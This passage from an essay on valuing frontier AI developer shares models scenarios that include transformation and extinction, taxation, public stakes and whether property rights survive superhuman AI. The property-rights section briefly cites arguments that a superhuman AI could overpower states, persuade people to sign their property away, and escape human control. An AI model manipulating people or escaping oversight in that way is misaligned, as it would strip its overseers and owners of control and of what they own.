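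Some investors had protections beyond the right to get their money back. Gornall and Strebulaev found that 15% of the unicorns had guaranteed recent investors a return if the company went public, 24% had given them a veto over listing at a low price, and 30% had promised to pay them before all other investors. Common shares had none of these protections and were overvalued by 56%. After they adjusted for investors' terms, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

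Valuing all of Anthropic's common shares at one price doesn't cause this error. According to its prospectus, the two classes with a claim on profits differ only in voting and conversion rights.

Protections also matter less when outcomes are extreme. Investors convert after a huge success and recover almost nothing after a collapse, so their right to be paid first helps mainly in moderate outcomes. If volatility in the example is 120% instead of 80%, V rises to about $426 million, closer to the headline valuation.

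The backsolve divides up a price that investors have already paid, so it can't show whether they paid too much. If they overestimated a tiny chance of an enormous success, V includes their mistake. The volatility figure determines the model's upper tail. At 80% volatility, the model gives a weight of only 0.7% to the company being worth more than 20 times V in five years. Accounting Today's *Forthcoming AICPA Guidance Solidifies Valuation Methods for Complex Equity Capital Structures* suggests that the method is more applicable when less is known about the future. This is true in that the method needs no list of scenarios, but someone still has to choose the volatility.

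### What professional guidance recommends

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the main American guide to valuing private-company shares given as pay, and released a draft update in December 2025. The guide isn't binding, but it gives the institute's view of best practice, according to Deloitte's *AICPA Releases Working Draft of Updates to Guide on Valuation* (2026).

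The two most common methods are the option method and the scenario method, according to Equity Methods' *What's New in the AICPA “Cheap Stock” Guide*. In the scenario method, an analyst identifies possible outcomes for the company, such as a listing, a sale or a closure, works out what each share class would receive in each one, and averages the payouts, weighted by probability.

Each method has weaknesses that matter for an AI developer. The option method uses one sale date for every outcome, although successful companies may sell early and struggling ones late. It also assumes constant volatility, so it does not capture sudden jumps in value, and it leaves out later funding rounds whose investors might be paid first. The scenario method can handle jumps, but it is too simple if the analyst uses one date and one discount rate for every scenario.

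The draft therefore recommends combining them. In an example from Equity Methods, a company has an 80% chance of going public in nine months. The analyst gives 80% weight to a high value that treats all shares alike, and 20% to an option model that assumes a three-year wait, in case the listing falls through. Analysts can add refinements, but Equity Methods warns that a model with too many speculative inputs may become meaningless.

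Analysts also have to update a valuation between funding rounds. The Journal of Accountancy recommends choosing assumptions that reproduce the price of a recent transaction, then changing them to reflect what has happened since. This at least forces an analyst to explain why the value has moved.

### One company, four futures

The scenario method suits a frontier AI developer because an analyst can include a transformative outcome and extinction directly. Suppose a company pays no dividends for ten years, issues no new shares, and then ends up in one of four states:

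| State in ten years | Probability | Value of the company | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary success | 70% | $1 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| Transformative outcome | 15% | $20 trillion | $3.0 trillion |
| Business failure | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Human extinction | 5% | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of $3.7 trillion, discounted at 10% a year for ten years, is worth about $1.43 trillion today ($3.7 trillion ÷ 1.10¹⁰). The 10% rate covers the wait and ordinary market risk. The risks of failure and extinction are in separate rows of the table.

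Someone who buys at that price has an 85% chance of losing money, because the company ends up worth less than $1.43 trillion in three of the four states. In the fourth state, which accounts for 81% of today's value, the buyer makes 14 times their money.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Value today |
|---|---|
| None | $1.43 trillion |
| Extinction risk doubles to 10%, other states shrink in proportion | $1.35 trillion |
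| Ordinary success is worth $0.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion | $1.29 trillion |
| Failure risk doubles to 20%, other states shrink in proportion | $1.27 trillion |
| Discount rate is 12% instead of 10% | $1.19 trillion |
| Five points move from the transformative state to ordinary success | $1.06 trillion |
| Shares have only a 50% chance of being honored in the transformative state | $0.85 trillion |

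Doubling the risk of extinction from 5% to 10% lowers the value by $75 billion. Assuming a 50% chance that the shares are honored after a transformation lowers it by $578 billion, nearly eight times as much. Extinction risk would have to rise to about 44% to have the same effect.

The reason is that extinction reduces the expected payoff only in proportion to its probability, whereas doubt about ownership affects the outcome that accounts for nearly all the money. This result depends on the invented numbers. If a transformation had only a 1% chance, with the other 14 percentage points going to ordinary success, a 50% chance of the stake being honored would lower its value by 10%, and doubling extinction risk would lower it by 5%. But investors who pay more than a trillion dollars for a company with a short history are usually counting on something like the second row.

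No one can measure whether the chance of transformation is 15% or 10%, yet the difference changes the price by a quarter. Investors' estimates of that chance can't be inferred from the price, either. Someone who assumes a 30% chance of transformation and a 50% chance that shares will be honored gets a price of $1.37 trillion, almost the same as in the main example.

### Who gets the $20 trillion?

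Shareholders could lose part of the payoff, most obviously to taxation, even if the courts still recognize their shares. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that once machines can replace workers entirely, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital, and only a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would keep inequality from becoming extreme. A 50% tax on the $20 trillion payoff would reduce the example company's value to $0.85 trillion, as would a 50% chance of losing the whole payoff.

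Trammell gives reasons to expect both heavy and light taxation. Governments would no longer need to let people keep what they earn to encourage work. But owners could move their investments abroad faster than they can now. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, the investor will have twice as much there as in the other country after about a decade. If capital earns 100%, this takes less than a year.

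Governments could also take shares instead of taxing profits. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a report that Sam Altman has suggested giving American public funds 5% of each leading AI company. In the example, a free 5% stake would cost the other shareholders $71 billion, about as much as doubling the risk of extinction would.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% government stake in major AI companies. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, values that stake at $7 trillion. If the government paid nothing for it, the other half of the example company would be worth $0.71 trillion. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have a reason never to let these companies fail. Even if rescues turned every business failure into an ordinary success, the other shareholders'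 half would rise only slightly, to $0.73 trillion.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that President Trump has also been open to partial public ownership. None of this makes a large transfer likely, but an investor can no longer treat it as a fringe idea.

Full nationalization is another possibility. Educating Silicon suggests that a superhuman AI would give a private company so much power that the state might take it over, in which case citizens of the leading country could capture most of the value. The price then depends on how much shareholders are compensated. If the government paid them $1 trillion for a company worth $20 trillion, the shares would be worth $0.33 trillion today, compared with $0.27 trillion if it paid nothing.

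Dilution can reduce existing shareholders' fraction of a company even without government action. This happens when the company sells new shares to pay for computing power or gives them to employees. If the example company could reach the same values only by giving new owners 30% of its shares in every state, today's shares would be worth $1.0 trillion. The money raised doesn't add to this figure, because the company needed it to reach those values.

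Shareholders might also keep their shares and still fall behind. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares them to landowners in the Industrial Revolution. Industrialists started with much less wealth but soon overtook the landowners, because factories earned far more than land and could expand more easily. If AI creates new kinds of capital, shares in today's developers could likewise become a small part of total wealth.

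Finally, shareholders might collect everything in a world where money matters less. If an extra dollar were only a tenth as useful to them there, they should value the stake at $0.39 trillion today.

These dangers are greatest if the company becomes extremely valuable, which is the outcome that justifies the price. A company worth $20 trillion would attract far more attention from voters, tax authorities and rivals than one worth $1 trillion. An analyst should therefore not assume that investors are as likely to keep a very large payoff as a smaller one.

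### Will property rights survive?

The blogger Scott Alexander sets out the optimistic case for shareholders in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. If AI did all the work and gave everyone equally good investment advice, existing fortunes would all grow at about the same rate, so people who owned AI shares before the transition would stay rich indefinitely.

Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* that such arguments depend on the assumption that humans will survive, remain the main owners of capital, and make sensible decisions among machines that can outthink them. They also depend on everyone respecting property claims indefinitely, however large the claims become.

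*On owning galaxies* argues that existing property rights won't survive superhuman AI. Property rights rest on the power to enforce them, and a superhuman AI would have more power than any state. The essay compares shareholders to the Aztecs, whose gold did not protect them from the Spanish. Even an AI that formally respected contracts might persuade people to sign their property away. A benevolent AI wouldn't protect investors either, since it would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over.

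Alexander replied in the comments with a middle possibility, in which an AI might follow its developer's written rules much as a good remote worker does, obeying the law and deferring to some kind of board. The old economy could then grow into the new one without a break. Rich people would want to preserve the existing order, and nobody would have time to replace it. Alexander defends this only as one of many scenarios and accepts that property rights may not survive.

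Another commenter doubted that shareholders would matter even then, because technological upheavals often bring new elites to power. Alexander answered that no one could take control without help from parts of the government and business, and that the people who helped might want to keep money valuable.

Another argument for survival is that AIs might need property rights too. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the interviewer summarizes Assadi's case as depending on property being a stable way to coordinate. If AIs owned things and traded with each other, stealing from humans could weaken a system they relied on. *On owning galaxies* objects that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting that of humans.

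People without economic power have sometimes kept their legal claims. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that developed countries make large payments to elderly and disabled people whose labor has little market value. They see no law of nature that would stop such arrangements from continuing, though they understand why people would want a stronger guarantee. But these payments depend on a working state, and voters who support pensions might also vote to tax shareholders heavily.

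Ownership could also weaken gradually. According to *Keeping capital is the challenge*, convincing AI-generated falsehoods may make it harder for owners to prove what they own or check that they are receiving everything they are owed.

In the example, property rights need to last only long enough for the investor to collect and spend the money. The investor could also sell before the transformation, but a buyer with the same doubts about ownership would pay less because of them, so selling early helps only if the buyer is more optimistic.

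The pessimists have the better case if people lose control of AI, because no court could then enforce a share certificate. If people keep control, Alexander's continuity argument is a reason to think complete confiscation less likely, but taxes or public stakes could still take a large part of the gain. Neither side has evidence to justify a precise probability, so an analyst should treat 100% as an assumption that needs defending.

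### Count each risk once

Some analysts raise the discount rate when the future looks frightening. This counts extinction twice if the rate already covers every way shareholders could lose everything, since that includes extinction as well as bankruptcy.

In the example, the average payoff in the two states that pay anything is $4.35 trillion. Discounting that at 11.8% gives $1.43 trillion, the same value as discounting the average across all four states at 10%. The extra 1.8 percentage points therefore account for the entire 15% chance of getting nothing.

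A 5% chance of extinction over ten years is about 0.5% a year. If the analyst now adds half a point to the 11.8% "for extinction", the value falls to $1.36 trillion, as if the chance of extinction were about 9%. Adding five points instead would cut the value to $0.92 trillion, equivalent to an additional 35% chance of losing everything. Few people would choose that figure if they had to state it as a probability.

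A rate based only on the failure records of past startups does not include the risk of human extinction, because none of those startups failed that way. The analyst still needs to allow for that risk, preferably as a separate scenario.

### Publish the range

The $1.43 trillion figure depends most on two inputs, which the table below shows with failure held at 10% and extinction at 5%.

| Chance that shares are honored after a transformation | 10% chance of transformation | 15% chance | 20% chance |
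|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.29 trillion | $0.27 trillion | $0.25 trillion |
| 50% | $0.67 trillion | $0.85 trillion | $1.02 trillion |
| 100% | $1.06 trillion | $1.43 trillion | $1.79 trillion |

A buyer can find the cell closest to their own beliefs and compare its value with the asking price. In the top row, a greater chance of transformation makes the shares worth less because it reduces the chance of an ordinary success, in which the shares would have paid out.

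Lilleyman recommends building scenarios on identifiable claims about the world, such as "the government takes half the shares," instead of raising and lowering one forecast by fixed percentages. Events can make such claims more or less likely. Lilleyman also argues that a witness who explains a reasonable range is likely to withstand cross-examination better than one who defends a single number built on optimistic assumptions.

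A range is less convenient because a buyer must eventually offer one price, but they can still choose a cell and explain why. If the asking price is $1.5 trillion, only the bottom right cell justifies it, so the buyer knows they are betting that a transformation is likely and that their ownership is secure.

### A second account for everyone else's losses

A buyer may also care about the people who would die in the 5% state. At the lower, worldwide value of life used earlier, a 5% chance of extinction costs about $375 trillion, more than 260 times the example company's value. Subtracting that cost from the price would make the shares worthless to this buyer at any level of profit. It would also count the whole danger against the purchase, although most of it exists whether or not they buy.

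It is more useful to assess what the stake is worth to its owner, as calculated above, separately from how the purchase changes other people's prospects.

The second account depends on how the buyer gets the shares. If they buy from another investor on a stock exchange, the company receives no money, so the effect is probably very small. If they put $1 billion into a funding round, the company can spend it. Suppose the buyer believes this investment raises the chance of extinction by one in 10 million. The expected loss to others is then $750 million. A buyer who expected a profit of $300 million on the first account, and saw no other benefits to the public, would decline the deal.

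The second account can also favor buying, because a stake with enough votes to improve the company's safety policy might lower the risk. The entries in both accounts would be guesses, but keeping the accounts separate prevents a buyer from mistaking a high expected profit for a benefit to humanity, or from calling a share overpriced because they disapprove of what the company does.
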